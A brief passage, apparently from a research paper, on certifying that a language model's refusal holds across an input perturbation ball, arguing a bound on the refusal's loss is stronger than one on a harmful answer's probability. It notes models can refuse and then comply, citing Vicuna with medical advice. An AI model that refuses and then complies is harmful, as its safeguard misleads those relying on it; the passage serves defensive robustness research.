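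If a verifier could compute such a bound, the choice of loss would matter. A bound of 0.01 on the refusal's loss would limit the total probability of all other replies to 1% throughout the ball, whereas a bound on the harmful answer's probability would cover only one wording of one answer. The refusal's loss would still have to include the end of the reply, because a model can refuse and then comply, as Vicuna did with medical advice.
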